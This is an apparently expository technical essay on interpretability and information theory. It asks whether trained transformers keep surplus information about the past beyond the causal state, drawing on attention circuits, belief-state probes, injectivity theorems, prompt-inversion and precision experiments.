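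Oren and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers often behave in practice like recurrent networks with bounded memory. This describes how much of the cache the predictions depend on. It does not mean that training compressed the cache, since a separate algorithm deleted the entries in all these experiments. If anything, the ease of deletion is evidence that the cache holds more than the predictions need. The number of surviving entries is also an imperfect measure of the information left, because attention may already have copied information from deleted entries into surviving ones.

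In the random–random–XOR process, the causal state has an entropy of about 2.3 bits after 100 tokens. A transformer that predicts the next token exactly can have a final vector with only about 1.3 bits of entropy and a cache with up to about 68.9 bits. Its final vector then compresses the past more than the causal state does, but its cache may not compress the past at all.

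## How does attention recompute the state at each position?

A recurrent network can track the even process with a single bit, which it sets to A after a 0 and flips after a 1. A transformer layer can't pass a bit along the sequence like this, because it computes all positions in parallel from the vectors of the layer below. Each position has to compute the state from the vectors it can attend to.

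### Finding the last 0

For the even process, one lookup and some arithmetic are enough:

1. Attention at the current position puts its weight on the most recent 0.
2. It copies the position number of that 0. Subtracting this from the current position number gives the distance, which is the length of the run of 1s.
3. The feedforward part, or the next layer, works out whether the distance is even (state A) or odd (state B).

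In the sequence 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0, the most recent 0 at position 8 is at position 5, so the distance is 3 and the process is in state B. At position 9, the most recent 0 is still at position 5, so the distance is 4 and the state is A. The network computes this second state by looking up the same 0 again and measuring the new distance, rather than by flipping the previous state.

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the match scores, so the scores must be higher for 0s than for 1s, and higher for later 0s than for earlier ones. Suppose each token scores 5 times its position number, plus 100 if it is a 0. The latest 0 then receives over 98% of the weight after any run of up to 19 ones. At a run length of 20, the current token has the same score as the latest 0, and the circuit fails. Runs that long occur at only one position in 1,024, and larger scores would let the circuit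 handle longer runs.

The model therefore computes the run length, with its 2 bits of surplus information, as an intermediate step towards the causal state. The feedforward part adds the parity to the residual stream, and the run length stays there too unless some layer subtracts it. A slightly different circuit avoids computing the run length. If the position code marks odd and even positions, attention can copy only that mark from the last 0, and the feedforward part can compare it with the current position's mark. Both circuits give the same loss.

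Training can produce heads that attend to the latest informative position. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to track a walker that moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end. Some heads put their weight on the most recent position in the sequence at which the walker had reached a particular wall, much as the circuit above locates the last 0.

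### Adding up separate corrections to a belief

In many processes, no token reveals the state. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies what attention does in one such process, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays in the same state with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the new state's own token with probability α, or each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

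The best an observer can do is keep a belief state and revise it by Bayes' rule. For each new token, the observer starts from the previous belief, allows for a possible change of state, multiplies each state's probability by the chance that it would emit the token, and rescales the results to add up to 1. One attention layer can't carry out this recursion, because its output is a weighted sum of values, and in the first layer each value depends only on one token and its position.

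Piotrowski and colleagues therefore derived a version of belief updating that fits the restriction. It starts from the stationary belief π, which gives each state a probability of 1/3. For each past token, it works out how far that token alone would move the present belief away from π. Then it adds up all these corrections:

constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(present state | token at position s) − π].

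Older tokens count for less, because the hidden state may have changed since. If a state has probability p, one step later it has probability

(1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) = x + (1 − 3x)p,

so its distance from 1/3 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x. The correction from a token n places back is therefore (1 − 3x)ⁿ times the correction from a new one.

With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings used in training, the factor is 0.55. A new 0 raises the probability of the state it favours by 0.267, a 0 one place back by 0.147 and a 0 two places back by 0.081. The table compares the resulting sums with exact Bayesian beliefs.

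| Tokens seen | Probability of the state that favours 0, by separate corrections | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 0 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| 0 0 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.926 | 0.818 |

Separate corrections overstate repeated evidence because each one doesn't account for how far the other tokens have already moved the belief. The result may not even be a valid probability; for example, two 0s in a row give 1.21 when α = 0.9.

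The trained networks, which had a single layer and vectors of 64 numbers, matched this account closely. Their attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell off with distance roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The values for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Across all sequences of up to ten tokens, the vectors after attention formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs and differed from the exact ones. The feedforward part then stretched and compressed this fractal to closely match the exact belief geometry.

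The theory also predicted that a single head would fail when x is greater than 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, for instance, the process always leaves its current state, so a token from one step ago is evidence against its favoured state now. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternating signs that result. Networks with one head predicted worse in this range and captured the belief geometry incompletely. Networks with two heads, whose values pointed in opposite directions, recovered it.

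The match was best for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the input vectors at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction. Mess3 is also a favourable case because every sequence of tokens is possible and old evidence fades. In the even process, each additional 1 reverses the forecast however long the run of 1s is, which a sum of fading corrections would approximate poorly.

A one-layer transformer computes its keys and values before its beliefs, so the belief at position 9 can't contribute to the one at position 10. The network builds each belief afresh from the tokens. This doesn't show whether it would discard surplus information, and Mess3 is a poor test of that. Different histories generally lead to different beliefs in this process, so there are few histories a network could merge.

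### Simulating an automaton without stepping through it

Deeper networks can combine tokens in stages. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a function that maps an automaton's old state to its new one. In the even process, a 1 swaps A and B, and a 0 leads to A. A network can combine these functions without first computing the state they act on. For example, two 1s cancel out, and a 0 followed by a 1 leads to B from any starting state.

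A transformer can cover twice as many tokens with each layer. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two tokens. In the next layer, it combines its result with the one from two positions back, which covers four tokens. At this rate, seven layers cover 128 tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length.

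The partial results contain more than the causal state. In the even process, the effect of the last four tokens depends on whether they include a 0, so it shows whether the run of 1s is shorter than four. Together, the layers narrow the run length to one of the ranges 0, 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. Given the causal state, that range has an entropy of 1.72 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for the exact run length.

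A transformer can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. Liu and colleagues derive this result from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks automata down into simple components. For the class they call solvable, the components are counters that wrap around (such as a parity counter) and memory cells that a token can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either type. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves by induction that these components can be combined. Each component gets its own block of layers, a feedforward lookup table translates between blocks, and the total depth is the sum of the blocks' depths.

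The automata outside this class involve groups such as the permutations of five objects. A fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width and logarithmic precision can't simulate them on long sequences unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

These are proofs that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution, though training was often unstable. The networks were given the correct state at each position as a training label, a much more direct signal than next-token prediction. In further tests, the labels gave only partial information about the state, such as whether the walker was at a wall, and accuracy was still at least 99.6%.

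The parity networks probably computed an intermediate count. A layer can average over all positions to find the number of 1s, and its feedforward part can then convert this number to odd or even. For 100 fair random bits, the count has about 4.4 bits of entropy and the parity has 1. Such a network would need to be trained on most counts, but with fair bits the count rarely exceeds 65. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, particularly at counts that were rare in training, and it also fell on longer sequences. A recurrent network stayed at 100%. This indirect evidence suggests that the extra distinctions in the count affected the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs but not on familiar ones.

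### Which method do trained networks use?

Li, Guo and Andreas looked for these methods inside language models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track the order of three or five objects through sequences of 100 rearrangements, again with the state as the label. They trained linear probes to read the state from each layer. They also altered the first rearrangement, restored the original vectors for part of the sequence at a chosen layer, and checked whether the original answer returned.

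Both tests suggested combination in growing blocks. The proportion of states that the probes could read rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubled the block length. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses the proposed algorithms.

Some networks used a variation in which early layers computed whether the overall permutation was odd or even, and later layers worked out the rest in growing blocks. Probes could read this parity from the early layers of those networks, but in the others it was linearly readable only at the last layer or not at all. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Both kinds of network learned the task, although those without the early parity step tended to generalise better to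 longer sequences.

Combining rearrangements in growing blocks can leave much more information than the current order requires. At position 100, the method first finds the combined effect of the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 rearrangements. If the rearrangements are uniformly random permutations of five objects, each of these seven results has log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of entropy and is independent of the others and of the current order. The current order also takes 6.9 bits. If no later layer erased the seven results, they would add about 48 bits to that, compared with 691 bits in the full history.

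### What depth costs

A transformer could also imitate a recurrent network by using one layer per token. The second layer at position 2 would read the state the first layer computed at position 1, the third layer at position 3 would read the second layer's result, and so on. This passes on the state itself, but a network with 12 layers can take only 12 such steps.

| Method for the even process | Layers for 100 tokens | Result on the way to the state |
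|---|---|---|
| One token per layer | 100 | earlier states |
| Doubling the span | 7 | effect of the last 1, 2, 4, … tokens |
| Looking up the last 0 | 1 | run length, or just the last 0's odd–even mark |

The limit arises because attention carries information only upwards through the layers. A state that first appears in layer 7 at position 100 is available from layer 8 onwards at position 101, but not in layers 1 to 7. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that, during generation, information can return to the lower layers only through the emitted token, which carries at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. If a lower layer needs a result that first appears higher up, the network must compute that result in an earlier layer or operate without it.

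A transformer can write out intermediate steps as tokens, which then serve as a recurrent state that its lower layers can read. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention biased towards recent tokens, and the networks kept perfect accuracy on parity sequences longer than those in training.

### Do earlier positions prepare results for later ones?

Doubling works only if earlier positions hold partial results that later ones can use. In Li and colleagues' task, every position needs such results for its own answer, so it would compute them anyway. In ordinary text, a feature that will matter later may not help predict the next token. GPT-2 seems to depend little on preparing such features. Wu and colleagues trained it myopically, blocking the training signal from later losses, and this raised its loss by only 0.12.

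Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one. They trained a second GPT-2 to predict each next token using past hidden states from the ordinary model, so the second model did not need to prepare anything itself. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparation worsened next-token prediction only slightly.

In a synthetic task with sines, the ordinary transformer still prepared for later tokens even when about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its normalised loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training. The last hidden state also still contained single-token terms alongside the sum needed for the output.

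Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way features can arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where that feature is useful, it may also compute it elsewhere. They call this circuit sharing, and distinguish it from the direct training signal of the next token and the signal that comes back from later losses through attention.

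One of their tasks shows why the signal from later losses can be essential. A sequence begins with random tokens and continues with whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first part. One layer has to mark the tokens that come after an "A" so that the next layer can collect them. The marks don't help predict the random part, and two-layer networks never learned the task under myopic training, which removes the signal from later losses.

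Myopic training raised the loss of very small language models on simple children's stories from 2.53 to 3.29. This 0.76 gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the models and texts differed, so we can conclude little about language in general from the comparison. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so preparation must have mattered for something else.

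Rofin and colleagues also examined a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented squares that did not affect the next legal moves, though less accurately than squares that did. For the irrelevant squares, the estimated influence of the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero. The estimated influences of later losses and circuit sharing were both positive, and that of circuit sharing was larger.

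A square that doesn't affect the next move may affect a later one, so a sufficient statistic for the rest of the game has to include it. Such squares are therefore not surplus information in the sense used here. Circuit sharing could produce true surplus, however, because it can put a feature at a position even when no later prediction depends on it.

Evidence from larger models on natural text is mixed. Preparation mattered more in the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested. But in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features that most influenced later predictions, relative to their influence on the next one, contributed less to a linear forecast of tokens up to five places ahead. This fits the view that such forecasts mostly draw on features that already help with the next token. The data also matter, since *Internal Planning in Language Models*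 (2025) reports that information about upcoming tokens faded quickly for text from a formal grammar but persisted for a path-finding task.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tried using separate vectors to store state and to predict the next token. They inserted an extra "predict" token after each input token and applied the loss only at the predict tokens. Later positions could attend to all earlier input tokens, but only to predict tokens within a window of 64. This left the input positions largely free to store what later predictions would need.

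Validation loss fell by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. The additional tokens nearly doubled the computation in a forward pass of the larger models, and a control with the same amount of computation but no separation of the two jobs achieved most of the gain. Separating the jobs lowered the loss by about another 0.02 at every size. The separated models also relied more on stored entries, since removing those more than 64 tokens old hurt them 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it hurt the control.

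Losses at later positions can train a transformer to store a summary of the state. If layer 3 at position 50 holds the current order of five objects, layer 4 at position 60 can start from that order and combine only the ten rearrangements since. Training therefore favours computing the order at position 50 in a layer low enough for later positions to use. This helps most when recomputing the state would take more layers than the network has. For the even process, the benefit is close to zero, because one lookup finds the last 0 from any distance. Even where a stored summary helps later positions, discarding the partial results beside it doesn't reduce the loss.

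## How can one test whether a representation is minimal?

Leftover run lengths, partial results and old tokens don't raise the loss, so one has to look for them inside the network. This is usually done with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the belief state from the residual stream.

If a probe recovers the causal state S from a representation R, then H[S|R] is close to zero, which means R is sufficient. Minimality depends on H[R|S], which the probe doesn't measure because it can recover S without using all the information in R. Suppose a network's vector for the even process has two coordinates, the parity and the run length. A regression for the parity gives the run length a weight of zero and fits perfectly. It would fit just as well if the second coordinate were constant, although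 the surplus information would then be zero instead of 2 bits.

### Six tests for surplus information

Most tests for surplus information compare pasts in the same causal state, so they work best on processes whose causal states are known.

R is minimal when all the pasts in a causal state give the same vector. The most direct test is to run the network on equivalent pasts, such as 0 0 0 and 0 1 1, and check whether the vectors are exactly equal. A single pair that differs proves that there is some surplus, but the test doesn't show how much, because a difference in the ninth decimal place counts as much as a large one.

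Decoding past tokens from R helps estimate how much information R holds beyond the causal state S. The decoder must receive S as well as R, because S itself reveals something about the past. In the even process, the last token has an entropy of 0.918 bits. That token was certainly a 1 if the process is now in state B, and equally likely to be a 0 or a 1 if it is in state A, so knowing the state leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty. A decoder that extracts 0.252 bits about the last token has therefore found no surplus. Any excess over 0.252 bits is a lower bound on H[R|S]. Failure to decode more proves little, since a better decoder might succeed.

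One can also measure what share of R's variance lies within causal states rather than between them. This share is zero if R is minimal. But variance, unlike information, depends on scale. Shrinking a coordinate by a factor of a thousand cuts its variance by a factor of a million but leaves its entropy unchanged.

When the causal states are unknown, researchers sometimes use the effective rank instead. Teoh and colleagues, who take the measure from Roy and Vetterli, treat lower values as a sign of better compression. The vectors from many pasts form the rows of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure the spread of the rows along perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

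effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and two in the ratio 3 to 1 give 1.75. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a representation uses, not how much information it holds. A single coordinate could store the whole history as a binary fraction, giving an effective rank of 1 with no compression. A representation could also have an effective rank of 100 and hold no surplus information, if it gave each of a hundred equally likely causal states its own perpendicular direction.

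Erasure tests whether the network uses the surplus. One replaces the vector after a past with the average over its causal state, or with the vector after an equivalent past, and measures the change in loss. If the loss doesn't change, later computation didn't depend on the difference between the vectors, but the original vector may still have contained surplus information. A higher loss doesn't prove that the network uses the surplus, because an average can be a vector that the network never produces, and later layers may handle it badly. In a transformer, one must also replace the cache, or attention will read the original tokens again.

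The last test needs only the model's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider data generated by a finite automaton. They say that a model accepts a continuation if every token in the continuation gets more than some small probability. The threshold is necessary because trained models give every token some probability. To measure sequence compression, they pick a state and two sequences that lead to it, then look for a continuation that the model accepts after one sequence but not after the other. The pair scores 0 if they find one and 1 otherwise, and sequence compression is the average score.

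A model that ignores the past would get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether it treats sequences leading to the same state alike. Vafa and colleagues describe such a model for a version of Connect-4 in which players keep going until the seven-column board is full. The model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, even without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore also measure sequence distinction, which tests whether a model separates sequences that lead to different states. On this measure, the model identifies none of the continuations that are legal from one board but not from another.

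If a model continues equivalent pasts differently, it has kept some difference between them. Identical continuations don't show that its representation is minimal, because any perfect predictor produces them, including one that stores the full history. Sequence compression therefore detects surplus information only when it distorts the model's predictions. It can also disagree with effective rank. Two of the models that Teoh and colleagues trained on taxi routes had sequence compressions of 0.65 and 0.64 but effective ranks of 160.1 and 57.7.

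The table applies the tests to three possible final vectors for the even process, after 100 tokens. In each, the output layer reads only the parity, so all three predict perfectly. (The effective ranks are for vectors with their mean subtracted.)

| Test | Parity | Parity and run length | Parity and full history × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True surplus information | 0 | 2 bits | about 66.7 bits |
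| Equivalent pasts that collide | all | those with equal run lengths | none |
| Decodable once the state is known | nothing | run length | nothing, unless the decoder can read tiny differences |
| Share of variance within states | 0 | 95% | almost 0 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rise in loss after erasure | none | none | none |
| Sequence compression | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column has by far the most surplus, and only the collision test reliably detects it. A theorem shows that something like this column is the normal case, though it might look contrived.

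### Almost every transformer separates all prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a left-to-right transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it maps different prompts to different final vectors. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, exact real-number arithmetic, initial parameters drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

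It also assumes that the network's components are real-analytic, which means that near any point each one equals a convergent power series. The activation functions tanh and GELU are real-analytic, but ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, is not. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic activations.

The proof has five steps:

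1. Take two different prompts. The squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the parameters, because combinations of analytic functions are analytic.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero at just two points. (ReLU, by contrast, is zero on half of the line.)
3. One parameter setting that separates the prompts rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off every layer, so that the final vector is just the token's embedding plus its position code. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can put nearly all its weight on the first difference and copy it.
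4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters that make any pair collide also have total volume zero. A random draw misses them with probability 1.
5. Almost everywhere, a gradient step stretches and bends the space of parameters without flattening it. It cannot move a region of positive volume into the collision set, so the probability of a collision is still zero after training.

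Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the vectors at every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. Neither proof covers clipped gradients or low-precision updates.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that the final vector is the least compressed statistic possible. The vector determines the whole prompt, so its entropy equals the prompt's, which is the most that any function of the prompt can have. After 100 tokens of the even process, the surplus would be about 66.7 bits in almost every transformer, trained or not.

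The theorem applies only to finite training, so it is compatible with training that merges equivalent pasts for every practical purpose. If every step halved the distance between two equivalent pasts, the distance after 1,000 steps would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its original value, which is still not zero.

### Searching for collisions in language models

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched directly for collisions. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the final vectors of all 5 billion pairs in each of several models. No pair came within 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

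Hardly any of these pairs would be equivalent pasts, so the searches support the theorem but provide little evidence about minimality. In a more relevant experiment, they put 10,000 random Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The final vectors were still at least 3.494 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.227 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. But two prompts with the same most likely next word can give other words different probabilities, and the passage could become relevant again after the sentence ends. Some of the distance may therefore reflect information needed for prediction.

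Their measurements on GPT-2 Small suggest that a drop in dimension is not a reliable sign of merging. They appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. From the first layer to the last, the intrinsic dimension of the resulting vectors (roughly, the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally) fell from 20.8 to 16.4, while the smallest distance between them rose from 1.85 to 4.64. The rise in distance may not mean much by itself, though, since von Strauss found in other models that it mostly reflects longer vectors in later layers.

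### Why a perfect predictor can still merge two pasts

Hu and colleagues' perfect predictor is consistent with the theorem, even though it gives the pasts A and B the same final vector. They show only that such a predictor exists, and by the theorem, transformers that give two prompts exactly the same final vector have parameters in a set of volume zero.

Moving one of the vectors slightly removes the conflict. Suppose the final vector is (−1, 1) after A and (−1, 1.000001) after B. The next token is C in both cases, so the loss hardly changes. But the vector now determines which ending will follow, so it is a belief state in Hu and colleagues' sense. By this standard, almost every transformer has a final vector that is sufficient for the whole future, even if training did not put the information there and no part of the network can read it.

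The same adjustment also distorts H[R|S], the measure of surplus. Adding a copy of the history to a vector that holds only the parity raises the vector's entropy from 0.918 bits to 67.6 bits, however small the copy's magnitude. For vectors of real numbers, H[R|S] is informative only if one specifies the precision or the kind of decoder used to read the vector.

### Information that a decoder can use

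*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from it. The proposed alternative fixes a family V of decoders and measures how much access to R improves the best of them:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V[Y] − H_V[Y|R],

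where each H_V is the lowest average log loss that a decoder in V can reach, without R or with it. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. Under suitable restrictions it becomes the R² of a regression, so the usual score of a linear probe is itself a measure of usable information.

Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the usable information about Y beyond what another variable W provides. When Y is a past token and W is the causal state, this is the exact form of the decoding test.

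Usable information can increase as a network processes its input, although total information cannot. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a computed feature only makes existing information easier to use. In the even process, a linear regression of the parity on the run length explains less than 3% of the variance. Once a feedforward layer has computed the parity, a linear probe can recover it perfectly. Better probe performance at a later layer therefore doesn't show that the layer contains more information about the past.

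*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tests how much of a prompt a decoder can recover from one vector. Badger distinguishes a map that happens to be one-to-one on a finite set of inputs, which is almost guaranteed, from one whose inverse is feasible to find. He set the limit of feasibility at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. He froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, passed its final vector to a second network, and trained that network to reconstruct all 512 tokens of the input.

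The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the source was an untrained transformer. The method can do better when a vector is easier to read, since it got 33.5% with a frozen transformer trained to reproduce its own input. Much more training data and compute made little difference, as a Llama model with about a billion parameters gave 5.3%. Shorter inputs were easier, and the same Llama model gave 34.8% for 16 tokens.

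Token accuracy understates what the decoder learned. Its loss was 0.43 nats (about 0.6 bits) per token lower with the trained transformer than with the untrained one, or roughly 300 bits over the passage. Knowing the topic of a text would have this kind of effect, because it makes many words more likely without determining any of them. The topic also helps to predict what comes next, so these 300 bits need not be surplus. Measuring the surplus would require the causal states of English text, which nobody knows.

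Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It uses the vectors at every position of a layer and works from left to right, so it only has to identify one new token from each vector. The result is good evidence that old tokens remain usable in the stored vectors as a whole. It doesn't conflict with Badger's result, which concerns only the final vector.

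### Rounding and margins

Rounding can destroy information that exact arithmetic would preserve. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that some distinct sequences give final vectors arbitrarily close together. In the low-precision number formats common in language models, the difference can disappear, and the model then can't respond differently to the two sequences. They connect this with errors in counting and copying.

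Von Strauss measures the risk by the margin, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a set. The prompts stay distinct if every vector moves by less than half the margin, but a larger movement could make the closest two vectors meet at their midpoint.

He tested this by rounding the stored vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. No vectors collided at 8 bits per coordinate, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, so the vectors could still take finely spaced values.

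At any fixed precision, some long prompts must share the same final vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 needs 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and we can't tell from this count which ones share a vector.

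### The same theorem for recurrent networks

Nothing in the core of the argument is specific to attention. Von Strauss's version requires a finite set of prompts, vectors that depend analytically on the parameters, and at least one parameter setting that keeps all the prompts apart. A recurrent network with tanh activations is analytic, and a separating setting is easy to find. Let the state be a single number h that starts at 0 and follows

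new h = tanh(0.1 × old h + u),

with u = 1 for the token 0 and u = 2 for the token 1. Since h always stays between 0 and 1, the number inside the tanh is between 1 and 1.1 after a 0 and between 2 and 2.1 after a 1. The state therefore reveals the last token. Undoing the update then gives the previous state, which reveals the token before, and so on back to the start.

Almost every tanh network therefore separates all strings up to any fixed length. The training step of the proof also carries over if the updates don't flatten the parameter space, which is a condition on the second derivatives of the loss. State-space models are recurrent networks that update their state with a linear map. For one such model, *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) proves that suitable weights give different hidden states to any finite set of distinct inputs, so separating weights exist there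 too.

In exact arithmetic, a fixed-size recurrent state can hold the entire past. A transformer's final vector can too, so exact injectivity doesn't distinguish the two, and both almost surely fail the collision test.

The difference has to come from margins and precision. In the one-number example, changing a token ten steps back moves the state by less than 10⁻¹⁰, while 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding erases the old token. Other weights can preserve it for longer, but a state of 64 numbers at 16 bits never holds more than 1,024 bits. The cache of the small two-layer transformer described earlier gains 4,096 bits of storage with every token, and attention can bring an old token back into the current vector at full size however long ago it occurred.

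A fair comparison of recurrent networks and transformers would fix the precision and measure the distance between equivalent pasts as a fraction of the distance between causal states. It would also vary how long ago the equivalent pasts differed. The fraction should shrink for older differences in a recurrent network that forgets, while a transformer could keep it constant across its whole context.

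## Do trained transformers keep information they no longer need?

In exact arithmetic, almost every transformer's final vector contains a trace of the whole prompt. The theory doesn't settle how large these traces are after training, or whether later computation depends on them. Several experiments are relevant, but the best known test whether a network holds enough information to predict well, not whether it holds more than it needs.

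### Belief states in the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on Mess3, the process with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief about the hidden state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that token sequences can produce form a fractal inside this triangle. Although the network received only the tokens, a linear regression found a plane in its 64-dimensional final residual stream where the activations reproduced the fractal.

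A regression from 64 dimensions to a two-dimensional target could succeed by accident, so several controls tested for this. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. With the beliefs shuffled among the sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training as the loss fell.

For the random–random–XOR process, which has 36 belief states, the regression needed activations from all the layers together. A transformer can predict this process optimally without representing its belief states linearly, and Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-chosen weights that does.

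Like any successful probe, these regressions reveal little about surplus information. The one on Mess3 ignores 62 of the 64 dimensions, and that process has few equivalent pasts to merge anyway. The random–random–XOR process has many, since the number of possible pasts grows about fourfold every three tokens while the number of belief states stays at 36. But its regression gives all the pasts in a belief state the same target, so it favours directions in which their activations agree. Shai and colleagues plotted the individual activations around the centre of each belief state, but only within the regression's subspace, so the plot would not show any scatter in the remaining dimensions.

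### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Processes with a handful of hidden states don't represent language well, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in generated English. A language model with 2 billion parameters wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model by adding one of eight fixed directions to its activations, and the hidden variable determined which one. The variable moved around a ring of eight states, staying where it was with probability 0.95 and otherwise stepping to one of its two neighbours. The eight directions were unrelated in ordinary language, so the ring order came only from this rule.

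Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and compared it with an ideal observer. The observer was given the ring's transition probabilities and the probability of every token under each of the eight steering directions. Using Bayes' rule, it identified the current state correctly at 76.2% of positions. A linear probe on the new transformer's best layer did so at 57.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe explained about half of the variance in the observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

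Most of that success didn't depend on having learned the ring. A control transformer learned from text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the original documents, a probe of this network reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Both networks could detect the mark that each direction left on the text, and the remaining difference of 0.08 may come from the ring. The difference disappeared in the text before the variable's first move, where the transition rule gives no advantage, which supports this explanation.

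When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order. This could happen simply because the activations still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, for a few tokens after a move. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first move, the ring disappeared from the two leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance), but a weaker one remained. A circle fitted in the true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than under any of the other 2,519 orderings.

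Memory of the previous state would not necessarily be surplus, because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable. Even an ideal observer needs time to notice a move and should keep some belief in the old state until then. The experiment extends the evidence for belief states to more realistic text, but it can't distinguish surplus memory from memory that an ideal observer would also keep.

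### A coin that stops mattering

A more direct test uses information that stops being useful at a known point. Suppose that a coin flip affects the tokens up to position 50 and nothing afterwards. The result is part of the causal state until then, but after that a predictor can forget it without predicting any worse. If a decoder can still read the result from the residual stream at position 60, and the causal state there contains no information about it, then the decoder has found up to 1 bit of surplus information.

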